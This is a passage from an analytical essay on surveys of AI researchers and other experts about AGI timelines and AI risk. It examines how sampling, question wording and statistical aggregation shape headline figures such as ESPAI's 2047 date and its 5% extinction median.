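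Grace's other complaints are partly right. O'Donovan and colleagues name the arXiv categories and dates they used, so their selection is more transparent than Grace suggests, and the consent rule may explain why a fifth of the completed surveys are missing. But they call their approach a "convenience" sample and assume it has some self-selection bias. They did not compare respondents with non-respondents the way ESPAI did. Their questionnaire was available only in English, and just 8% of those who named a country worked in China.

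Of the researchers who answered, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and only 9% thought that the risks are greater. When the team asked for the one thing that worried people most, 3% named existential risk. But the team sorted these answers into about 50 categories, and even the most common worry, malicious use, made up only 11%. Alignment and control (4%) and disempowerment (1%) were counted separately from existential risk. Together, the three categories make up at most about 8%, which is still a small minority but more than twice the figure that the team emphasises.

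The same data show how much the mix of respondents matters. Of the researchers, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Among those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry and 2% named hype. Among those who disagreed, the figures were 1% and 10%. ESPAI will overstate worry about extinction if people who think AGI is inevitable are keener to answer surveys about the future of AI. O'Donovan and colleagues' survey could also understate that worry, if people tired of the hype are keener to answer a survey about AI and society.

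ESPAI is the better source for the share of researchers who see some risk of extinction, because it asked that question and checked its sample more carefully. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues better shows what researchers worry about when nobody suggests an answer.

### Association members and foreign-policy experts

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people. O'Donovan and colleagues describe the respondents as members of the association and report that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Of the respondents, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly.

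An association like AAAI covers the whole history of AI, and its members' answers seem to reflect this. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that more than 60% thought any system approaching human-like reasoning would have to be at least half "symbolic", relying on explicit rules and logic as well as patterns learned from data. Researchers who have spent decades on symbolic methods know problems that newcomers may overlook, but they also have a professional interest in those methods still being needed. With 475 answers, the margin of error on the 76% is only about four points, so the makeup of the group is a much bigger source of doubt than chance.

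The AAAI result is also consistent with ESPAI's dates, though people sometimes quote it as a contradiction. Someone can think that current methods will fail and still expect new ones to succeed by the 2040s. The Decoder reports that 70% of the AAAI respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place, although 82% wanted public control of any AGI that a private company develops.

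The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank and membership organisation, uses the word "expert" in yet another sense. Between April and June 2026 it asked its own members and those of partner institutes abroad how AI will affect world politics by 2035. Brandt and Segal state in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that the 362 responses are not a representative sample. Among respondents who gave details about themselves, 84% were based in North America, 41% were 65 or older and 1% were under 35. Only 17% worked mainly in AI or computer science, and 10%, about 23 people, worked mainly in economics or development.

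More than 80% of these respondents expected international AI governance to be more fragmented than coherent. That result deserves some weight because they are well placed to judge governments. They were less well placed to judge whether a few actors or dozens will be able to build the most advanced AI, which depends heavily on how much such systems will cost. On that question, 54% expected the technology to spread and 46% did not.

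Age explains much of that split. Among people aged 65 and over, 32% expected the technology to stay concentrated, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 61% of those aged 35 to 49. About 57% of the two younger groups combined expected concentration, so a membership list with fewer retired people would have produced the opposite majority. The survey can't show which age group is right.

CFR's short summary is less precise than its full results. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal write that more than 70% of respondents consider a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change. But respondents to the questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, didn't have to say which trigger was most likely. They rated how far each of seven events would shift their estimates *if* it happened within three years, and more than 70% thought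 that an accident would make governance more coherent. Also, 119 people stopped after the first two of the survey's four sections, so the policy results, such as the 5% who expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI, come from about 240 people.

### What a poll of 103 researchers can support

From 1 to 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 23 of them (22.3%) said AGI already exists. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained to do.

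If the 103 were a random sample of AI researchers, the margin of error on this share would be

1.96 × √(0.223 × 0.777 / 103) ≈ 0.08

or eight percentage points, which gives a range of about 14% to 30%. The poll is therefore decent evidence that a noticeable minority of publishing researchers think today's systems meet this definition, unless such people were unusually keen to answer. It can't show whether they outnumber the 24.3% who expect AGI within two years, because the difference between the two groups is two people.

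The answers are also slightly inconsistent. Anyone who thinks AGI exists should also think current methods are enough to build it, but only 20 people (19.4%) said they were enough, so at least three of the 23 who said AGI exists answered differently. Another 26.2% said current methods might be enough, and 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. These respondents seem more open to current methods than those in the AAAI survey, but the two surveys had different respondents and different questions, so they can't show that opinion in the field has changed.

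Newspapers and websites reported the Cybernews poll in ways that seem to conflict.

| Report | What it emphasised | Answers behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Playtech | Almost 40% want slower development | Almost 40% chose slowing down |
| Digital Journal | More than half favour slowing or stopping | The same 40%, plus 15.7% who chose a pause |
| Alliancy | Researchers mainly fear how people use AI | 37.9% chose malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years |

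The reports describe the same data. Sandle's Digital Journal article, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), combined two answers that Playtech reported separately. "Stopping" is a little strong, since Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* describes the pause as temporary. Alliancy also states that nearly two thirds of the researchers find a major risk to humanity within five years plausible, but it leaves out that, according to Playtech, the question was about AI systems capable of improving themselves.

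None of the three headline claims can be confidently extended to AI researchers in general. About 55% chose slowing down or pausing, with a margin of error of nearly ten points, so the true share could be well under half. Malicious use was the most common answer at 37.9%, ahead of economic and political disruption at 28.2%. That gap is only ten people, and its margin of error is about 16 points, wider than the margin on either answer alone.

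## How wording changes the answer

Two surveys of the same kind of people can give different results because of the wording of their questions. Survey designers can measure this effect by randomly giving respondents different versions of a question and comparing the answers. AI Impacts has run such experiments in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) since 2016.

### Every task or every occupation

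The best-known example is the gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). HLMI is reached when machines can do "every task" better and more cheaply than human workers. FAOL is reached "when all occupations are fully automatable", by the same standard. Respondents to both questions had to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

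The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For FAOL, the dates were 2037 and 2116. Counting from 2023, the expected wait for FAOL was about three and a half times as long as for HLMI at the 10% level, and nearly four times as long at the 50% level. The gap between the 50% dates was large in each survey, at 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the gap is a framing effect, but respondents may have seen a real difference between them. They might have thought an occupation is more than a list of tasks, since a surgeon also has to decide what to do and cope with surprises. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) cites the gap as proof of wording bias. One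 of the panel's researchers replied that people can reasonably dispute whether tasks and occupations amount to the same thing.

But deciding and coping with surprises are tasks too, and HLMI covers every task. On a literal reading, FAOL cannot come decades after HLMI. FAOL is even slightly easier to reach, because it requires only that "machines could be built" to do each job. A difference in meaning can explain the gap only if many respondents read "every task" loosely, as something like "most kinds of task". In that case, they gave 2047 as the date for something easier than HLMI as AI Impacts defined it.

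The questions that came before FAOL may also have mattered. FAOL respondents first forecast when machines could take over each of four jobs (truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher). They then named a job they expected to be among the last automated and forecast a date for it. The most common choices were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences and health care. Someone who has just given a very late date for one job cannot consistently give an earlier date for all jobs. The HLMI group was not prompted in this way to consider the hardest cases.

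This explanation is incomplete, because the gap also appears in the forecasts for single jobs. The combined forecasts put the full automation of surgeons and of AI researchers later than HLMI, although a machine that does every task better than people can do everything a surgeon does. People seem to become more cautious when they think about a particular job, even if they haven't first searched for the hardest one.

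The HLMI group, unlike the FAOL group, also had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". People forecasting FAOL could allow for a war or an economic collapse. They gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2037, while the chance of HLMI by then must have been between 10% and 50%, so 30% is a rough guess. For disruption alone to lower 30% to 10%, it would have to prevent two thirds of those cases within 14 years. Few researchers are likely to be that pessimistic, so this assumption probably explains only a small part of the gap.

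The gap probably arises because people imagine specific, difficult jobs when they read "occupations" and something vaguer when they read "every task". If so, it is mostly a framing effect, and neither date is clearly the profession's real forecast. News reports usually quote 2047, but if AI Impacts had asked only about occupations, the same researchers would be known for predicting that human-level machines were almost a century away.

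### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

AI Impacts also varied how it asked for forecasts. In 2023, the combined forecast of the 875 people who named years for fixed probabilities reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years. The combined forecast of the 837 who gave probabilities for fixed years took 34 years to reach 50%.

One random half of the sample expected HLMI by 2040 and the other half by 2057. The headline date of 2047 comes from pooling the two, so it depends partly on the decision to split respondents evenly. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

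An invented respondent shows how this can happen. Suppose Mira gets the fixed-probabilities format and answers 3 years for 10%, 17 years for 50% and 56 years for 90%. Her answers lie close to one of the simplest curves that AI Impacts could fit to them:

P(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/17)

Here P(t) is the probability that HLMI arrives within t years. According to this curve, Mira should give HLMI an 80% chance of arriving within 40 years. But if the survey had asked her in the fixed-years format, 80% might have seemed too bold, and she might have given lower probabilities.

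| Mira's probability of HLMI | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years | Time until 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated from her fixed-probabilities answers | 33% | 56% | 80% | 17 years |
| Typed in the fixed-years format | 20% | 35% | 55% | about 34 years |

Mira knows the same things about AI in both cases. She has no precise curve in mind, so she builds one from the numbers in the question.

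Grace and colleagues do not explain why asking about fixed years leads to later dates. Respondents may take the numbers in a question as hints. If a survey asks about 10, 20 and 40 years, they may assume that the outcome is uncertain over that period and avoid very high probabilities. The fixed-probabilities format encourages earlier dates, because it makes people name a year by which HLMI is 90% likely even if they doubt that it will ever arrive. AI Impacts accepts "never" as an answer, but respondents have to think of typing it.

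In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues used both formats to ask 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would have subjective experience (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They defined this as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceptions and feelings such as pleasure and pain.

| Median answer | AI researchers | US adults |
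|---|---|---|
| Fixed years: chance that such a system exists in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Fixed years: chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Fixed years: chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Fixed probabilities: year for a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Fixed probabilities: year for a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Fixed probabilities: year for a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and compared the 50% dates from the two formats. They found no significant difference (p = 0.88). If the format had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least as large as theirs 88% of the time. In ESPAI, by contrast, the format doubled the waiting time.

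The raw answers still differ for the more distant future, in the same direction as in ESPAI. US adults who were given fixed years put the median chance at 60% by 2100, while those who were given fixed probabilities put the chance at 90% by 2075. Dreksler and colleagues point out that nobody could choose "never" in the fixed-probabilities format, which may have made its dates too early.

They also asked directly for the chance that AI will *never* have subjective experience, and the median US adult answered 25%. Anyone who gives that answer or a higher one cannot think the chance that AI will have subjective experience will ever reach 90%. So about half of the adults who got the fixed-probabilities format probably had to name a year that contradicted their own view.

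The 50% dates agreed in this study but not in ESPAI, perhaps because the two surveys offered different fixed years. Dreksler and colleagues offered dates as late as 2100, which gave cautious people room to go above 50%, while ESPAI's HLMI question stopped at 40 years. Or perhaps people think differently about machine consciousness and machine ability. We can't tell until someone varies the range of years within one survey. Either way, we can't correct a fixed-years forecast by halving it, because the size of the effect varies between surveys.

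The effect matters less for trends than for dates. AI Impacts used the same two formats in 2022 and 2023, so any bias they cause should be similar in both years. Among people who were given fixed probabilities, the typical time until a 50% chance of HLMI fell by about 12 years between the two surveys. Even the fixed-years group in 2023 expected HLMI sooner than the combined 2022 sample did, in 34 years rather than 37. The researchers' opinions had moved, though the survey doesn't establish whether their new date was 2040 or 2057.

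Anyone forecasting a quantity faces the same choice. They can give the probability that the result will fall in each of several ranges, or name the values that it has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of staying below. LEAP uses the second method. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) described a significant gap in research on the two methods, so LEAP's numbers could also depend on the format.

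### Percentages or one-in-X odds

The largest wording effect on record, for questions about extinction, appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2023 report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The institute ran the experiment on members of the public, not on the tournament's experts or superforecasters.

First, 912 college graduates gave percentages. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample the probabilities of ten events, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then gave their own estimates in the form "1 in X".

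This time the median for human extinction was 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million. The first figure is 750,000 times lower than 5%:

0.05 × 15,000,000 = 750,000

The experiment can't show what caused the drop, because the institute changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time. The respondents were also answering for the second time. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one commenter attributed the drop to the format, arguing that people mostly see percentages used for events that could easily go either way, such as elections, and "1 in X" used for lotteries. Another suspected the examples and proposed a test in which some people would get rare events written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning, and others would get one-in-X odds with common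 events, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five.

The lower answers are not obviously better. A median of 1 in 15 million makes human extinction this century less likely than a given baby becoming president. The XPT's experts and superforecasters put the risk from natural causes alone, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, which is 600 times the graduates' one-in-X median for all causes. Neither format is a neutral way to ask about extinction. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), readers comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may take the larger number for the larger risk, but the same work recommends frequencies over percentages for chances below 1%, where percentages need decimals.

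The important question for expert surveys is whether AI researchers would react the same way. In ESPAI they typed percentages, and their median probability of human extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%. If most of them meant something like one in a million, one of the most quoted findings about AI risk would be a result of asking for percentages.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace gives several reasons to doubt this. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would naturally type 0 or 1, not 5. If 5% really means less than 1%, the many answers of 10% and 50% would also be hard to explain. Grace adds that, as far as AI Impacts knows, only one study has found the effect. Even if others confirm it, someone would still have to show that the lower answers are more reliable.

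Grace's last reason is that people who have thought hard about the subject have had time to come across other rare events and lower their estimates. But in 2023, respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them.

The point about whole numbers rules out rounding but not anchoring, in which a number or scale in the question pulls the answer towards it. Someone with only a vague feeling that extinction is "unlikely but possible" has no tiny number to round, but may choose 5 because it looks about right on a scale from 0 to 100. Comparing respondents by how much they have thought about the danger is also weaker evidence than it seems. As Grace and colleagues acknowledge, people may think about a danger because they already worry about it.

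The critics' argument also doesn't depend on the full effect carrying over to researchers. If asking for one-in-X odds lowered researchers' answers by a factor of only 100, the median would fall from 5% to 1 in 2,000. In the online discussion, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that the XPT's experts mostly had settled views and its superforecasters were used to probabilities, so the format probably affected both groups less than the public. The critic agreed, but said a smaller effect could still lower answers by a factor of a thousand or more.

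Some evidence suggests that practised forecasters will give very small probabilities even when asked for percentages. In the XPT, the superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was 0.0001%. AI researchers are good at mathematics, but most have no such practice at forecasting, and many ESPAI respondents had barely thought about the subject before. Grace and colleagues concede that a similar effect might apply to their respondents.

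The experiment is therefore a strong reason to ignore the general public's percentages for extinction, and a weaker reason to doubt AI researchers' percentages. It has little bearing on dates for HLMI, which depend on probabilities near 50%. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute told Rodriguez and Harris that nobody knows how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events, because most of the evidence on forecasting comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better methods for low probabilities among the topics the institute wanted to study next.

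### Different wordings of the extinction question

The three versions of ESPAI's own extinction question test smaller changes in wording. The basic version is about disasters caused by "future AI advances". The second adds "within the next 100 years", and the third replaces AI advances with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The medians in 2023 were 5%, 5% and 10%. In 2022, AI Impacts used only the basic and control versions, and the medians were also 5% and 10%, although only 149 and 162 people answered.

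This stability is good evidence that no single phrase produces the concern. Respondents who never saw the words "inability to control", which might frighten people, still gave a median of 5%. The repeated pattern also suggests that people were not answering at random.

However, respondents answered all three versions in percentages, and each version combined extinction with disempowerment. If the percentage format inflates the answers, it inflates all three, so comparing them cannot reveal the inflation.

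Some of the stability is slightly suspicious because the questions were not equivalent. A disaster at any time should be more likely than one within 100 years, but both medians were 5%. Perhaps most respondents think that if AI destroys humanity, it will do so this century, or perhaps 5% is a stock answer for anything that seems unlikely but serious. Respondents do seem to have paid some attention to the time limit, though. When the question included it, 41% gave at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% when it didn't. The six-point gap is slightly more than chance would easily explain, since its margin of error is just under five points.

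AI Impacts has never asked one group about extinction alone and another about disempowerment alone. Grace suspects that people think of different causes when they read the two words, so comparing two such groups could reveal more than the existing comparisons do. If the answers for extinction alone were much lower, people could no longer quote the 5% as the chance that everyone dies.

Not every change of wording matters. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,329 people how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave them all examples of such research. Half also saw an example about finding and reducing bias in AI models. The extra example made no measurable difference (p = 0.56), though it might have been expected to attract researchers who care more about discrimination than about extinction. People can answer a question about priorities with an opinion they already hold, but they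 usually have to work out a date for HLMI or a probability of extinction on the spot, which gives the wording more influence.

### What a survey designer can do

Random assignment is the most useful tool, provided the designer changes one thing at a time. AI Impacts could separate the possible causes of the HLMI gap by independently varying whether the question says "tasks" or "occupations", whether it includes the assumption about disruption, and whether the questions about single jobs come before it. That makes eight versions. The 2,488 usable answers to the HLMI and FAOL questions in 2023 would have provided about 311 for each version, enough to detect a difference much smaller than 69 years.

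A survey designer can test new wording and still track the trend from earlier rounds by randomly assigning half the sample to the old wording and half to the new. Answers to the old wording can be compared with earlier rounds, and the difference between the halves shows how much the new wording matters. But halving the sample makes the margin of error for each half about 40% wider.

Survey designers should publish the result for each version of a question as prominently as the combined result. Grace and colleagues do report that the two formats gave 17 and 34 years, but the figure most people see is the combined one, 2047. "Between 2040 and 2057, depending on the format" is less convenient to quote, but it gives readers a much better idea of how firm the forecast is.

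Think-aloud interviews, like those AI Impacts held about its new questions in 2023, can explain differences that an experiment only measures. Interviews about the older questions could reveal which jobs people imagine when they read "all occupations", and whether they take "every task" literally. Interviewers could also restate small probabilities in another form, telling someone who typed 5% that this means 5 chances in 100, or 1 in 20, and asking whether they want to change their answer. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends using several formats for similar reasons when presenting risks to the public.

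None of these methods shows which version gives the most accurate answers. Designers can measure accuracy only with questions whose outcomes they can check, and LEAP has an advantage over ESPAI here. The LEAP researcher who replied to the critic in 2025 wrote that the panel was already testing framing. If LEAP randomly assigned formats to questions that resolve within a few years, it could score the forecasts from each format against the outcomes.

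Such a test could work even for rare events, because people's answers differ so much between percentages and one-in-X odds. Suppose that people forecast 100 unrelated, unlikely events, and typically give each a 5% chance when asked for a percentage and a 1 in 15 million chance when asked for odds. If the percentages are right, about five events should happen, and the chance that none will is about 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰). If the odds are right, almost certainly none will happen. The result might not carry over to human extinction, but it would show which format people handle better when the true chance is small.

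## How many answers become one headline number

ESPAI's best-known result, the year 2047, was calculated from 1,714 people's answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and didn't have to match any one person's answer. Another reasonable calculation on the same answers can give a different date. People also misreport the result by describing it as the answer to a question that wasn't in the survey, or by quoting it years later as if it were current.

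### From three answers to a curve

Before combining the 2023 answers, AI Impacts discarded just under 8% of the 17,793 sets of three year-probability pairs, mostly because they were incomplete or inconsistent. Some people's probabilities added up to 100%, apparently because they had split that total among the three years.

Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers, averaged the curves and took the year in which the average reached 50%. In a gamma distribution, the relative likelihood that the event happens t years from now is

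f(t) = t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) θ^k)

The scale θ stretches the curve over more or fewer years, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. The shape k determines how the chance of the event changes over time. If k is 1, an event that has not happened yet is equally likely in every year, and the curve is called exponential. If k is above 1, the event is unlikely at first and becomes more likely later. A computer picks the k and θ that bring the curve closest to the person's three answers.

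The curves put the answers on a common scale, which is necessary because half the respondents named years and the other half named probabilities. But every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, so the method treats every respondent as certain that machines will one day do every task better than people, even those who think this may never happen.

AI Impacts records a typed "never" as 100,000,000 years. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years and a 50% chance within 50, and types "never" when asked when the chance will reach 90%. The best-fitting gamma curve passes almost exactly through the first two points but reaches 90% after about 150 years. Grace and colleagues found that their results barely depend on which huge number stands in for "never", probably partly because the fitted curve misses that point anyway.

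Very few people typed an answer of "never". Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives averages of the raw answers from 2023. Among the people who named years, the average wait for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50. With 875 people in that group, about four answers of "never" would be enough to produce that average. By contrast, 28 of the 170 people in Müller and Bostrom's survey ticked its "never" box for the 90% point. Many ESPAI respondents may have had doubts but not thought to type "never". The half who were given fixed years could not answer "never" and could only give low probabilities for those years.

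### A worked example

Suppose three people forecast the same event. The first thinks it has an even chance of happening within 5 years, the second within 10 and the third within 200. To keep the arithmetic simple, give each of them an exponential curve, where m is the person's median wait:

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

After 13.5 years, the three curves are at 84.6%, 60.8% and 4.6%. Their average is 50%, so AI Impacts' method gives a headline date 13.5 years away. The median of the three waits is 10 years, and the mean is about 72.

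The differences grow if the third person becomes more sceptical.

| Third person's median wait | Median of the three waits | Mean of the three waits | Average curve reaches 50% | Average curve reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 10 years | 72 years | 13.5 years | 147 years |
| 2,000 years | 10 years | 672 years | 14.4 years | 1,474 years |
| Never | 10 years | no finite answer | 14.5 years | never |

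One sceptic can make the mean predicted wait as long as they like. Averaging everyone's probability curves instead limits each person's influence on the 50% date, because nobody can assign a probability below zero. But the date then barely reflects how strongly a sceptic disagrees. Someone who expects to wait 200 years moves it by almost as much as someone who rules the event out altogether.

The sceptic affects the 80% date instead. Once the other two are nearly certain, any further rise in the average comes almost entirely from the sceptic's curve. A headline that gives only the 50% date doesn't show this effect.

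Another option is to take the middle curve in each year rather than the average. In this example that is always the second person's curve, which reaches 50% after 10 years and 80% after about 23, whatever the third person thinks. The resulting forecast looks much more confident than the average, even though nobody's answer has changed.

### What the reanalysis changed

In December 2024, AI Impacts published Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 survey. Weinstein-Raun (2024), a co-author of the original paper, recommended the reanalysis in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* to anyone interested in the choices involved. Adamczewski had to write new code because the old analysis required running a collection of files by hand in an order nobody had written down.

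Adamczewski first criticized the use of the gamma distribution, which the original paper had never justified. The distribution has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of a person's answers exactly but usually not all three. Most of the fits were acceptable, but in some of the worst, the curve matched two answers and was far off on the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to about one in 5,000.

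Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points, and the combined forecast hardly changed. Readers can't inspect the full mathematics of the flexible curves, which belong to Adamczewski's own commercial software, but this matters little because other standard distributions barely changed the forecast either.

The choice between the average and the middle curve mattered more. For both HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL), the middle curve starts below the average one and later overtakes it, so it concentrates the forecast in fewer years. The average describes individual opinions particularly poorly for FAOL, because by 2080 the individual curves form two large clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, and the average falls between them.

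Adamczewski preferred the middle curve, but had "very low" confidence that it was an improvement. Some forecasting researchers recommend a third method, the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and this method gives 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 1%. That makes sense only if the second person has good reason to be so confident. The method doesn't work for ESPAI because many respondents gave 0% or 100%, and a single 0% can make the whole result zero.

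The change with the largest effect was combining the HLMI and FAOL answers. Adamczewski treated them as two wordings of one question and gave them equal weight.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

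The FAOL row comes from Adamczewski's own run of the original method, which is why its middle date is 2110 rather than the published 2116. The 80% date is as late as 2843 because of the sceptics, who also account for the 147 years in the worked example.

Most of the move from 2047 to 2073 must come from adding the FAOL answers, because the 50% dates stayed close to the original ones when Adamczewski analysed the two questions separately with the new method. The middle curve mainly narrowed the range. The combined forecast takes 55 years to go from 20% to 80%, compared with 79 years for HLMI alone and almost 800 for FAOL alone.

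Adamczewski makes a practical argument for combining the questions into a single date, 2073. People will remember only one number however the results are reported, and so far they have mostly picked the earlier one, 2047. Of 20 academic works that cited the 2023 survey, seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both. A combined date would end this selective quotation, but it falls in a gap between two groups of answers, and there is no more evidence for weighting the questions equally than for the original choice. If the wording alone can move the date by 69 years, reporting both dates is more honest than combining them.

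Adamczewski's other recommendation, to show how much respondents disagree, is easier to accept. The original charts had a narrow band around the combined curve, labelled a 95% confidence interval. The band shows how precisely the survey measured the average, but a casual reader could easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart. Even the middle half of respondents gave answers ranging from a 1% to a 60% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048.

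### A vote share reported as a probability

LEAP usually reports a median of medians, which is the middle value among the panelists' own central estimates. It also calculates an average curve, and the two methods give similar results for many questions. For example, the median expert expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 25% of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, and the midpoint of the average curve was 22.8%.

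For one question in LEAP's first survey, the organisers reported averages instead of medians. The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, and they wanted the three percentages to add up to 100, which medians need not do. The average for rapid progress was 23%, compared with a median of 20%, and the average for slow progress was 28%.

The dispute was about what these percentages measured. In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would best match the rapid scenario, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, completes years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. But the survey had asked panelists to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, so the paper presented a forecast of vote share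 as a probability.

For example, an election analyst may expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Nobody could work out the 90% from the 55% without knowing how uncertain the analyst is about the vote. Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* raised this problem ten days after the paper came out, using the 2020 US presidential election as the example.

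For LEAP, the link between the two numbers depends on how well panelists expect the panel to judge. Let p be someone's probability of rapid progress, a the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and b the share that would choose it otherwise. The vote share they should expect is

p × a + (1 − p) × b

Someone who believes p is 23%, a is 90% and b is 20% should answer 36%. An answer of 23% could come from very different beliefs about p, a and b.

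| Would choose "rapid" if progress is rapid | Would choose "rapid" if it isn't | Probability of rapid progress behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The original wording was right only in the first case, where the whole panel votes correctly. A correct vote from everyone is plausible for an event that everyone can recognise, such as a volcanic eruption, but much less likely when people have to decide which of three long descriptions comes closest to the state of AI.

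A co-author of the paper defended the design in reply to Bouchard. Nobody can look up in 2030 whether progress was "rapid", so answers to a direct question about it could not be scored or win a prize for accuracy. Asking about the panel's verdict makes both possible, on the assumption that a large group of experts will judge better than any one of them. Ezra Karger gave titotal another reason, which is that a panelist determined to call progress rapid whatever happens can still give a useful forecast of what everyone else will say.

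These are good reasons to include such a question, but its answer still isn't a probability of rapid progress. As titotal replied, someone may predict an even split because they think rapid progress is 50% likely, or because they think the panel will answer at random. Both people would give the same answer, so we can't distinguish them from the survey results.

Panelists may also have misread the question. The scenarios ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted misreading it, and members of the public were given the same text. If most people mistakenly gave their own probability of rapid progress, then "a 23% chance" is roughly what they meant, and interpreting their answers by the question's literal wording is misleading. The organisers had already dropped a question about AI in schools from the same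 set of surveys because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways.

### Was "slow" slow enough?

Bouchard's original complaint was instead that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It could also make a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, though slowly and with occasional help. Panelists who expected less had no slower scenario to choose. Bouchard also suspected that calling such a future "slow" would pull forecasts towards faster progress. He pointed out that Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable general household robot until 2032.

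The author who replied said that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that panelists could understand this. According to the author, more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse. Some panelists had even objected that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

Another commenter noticed a related problem. People who disagree about what AI can do today will place the same forecast in different scenarios, so the answers mix opinions about the present with opinions about the future. The paper made this worse by describing the slow scenario in one place as a plateau close to current abilities, which doesn't fit a world with robots that load dishwashers. Someone who read only that summary would think experts saw a 28% chance of AI progress nearly stopping.

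The scenario soon looked less ambitious on software. By spring 2026, METR had found that a model could complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time, which probably means it could complete about half of eight-hour tasks. This supports the organisers' choice of scenario more than their choice of question. We still don't know whether the label "slow" influenced the answers, because nobody gave a random half of the panel a version with a lower starting point.

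### The correction

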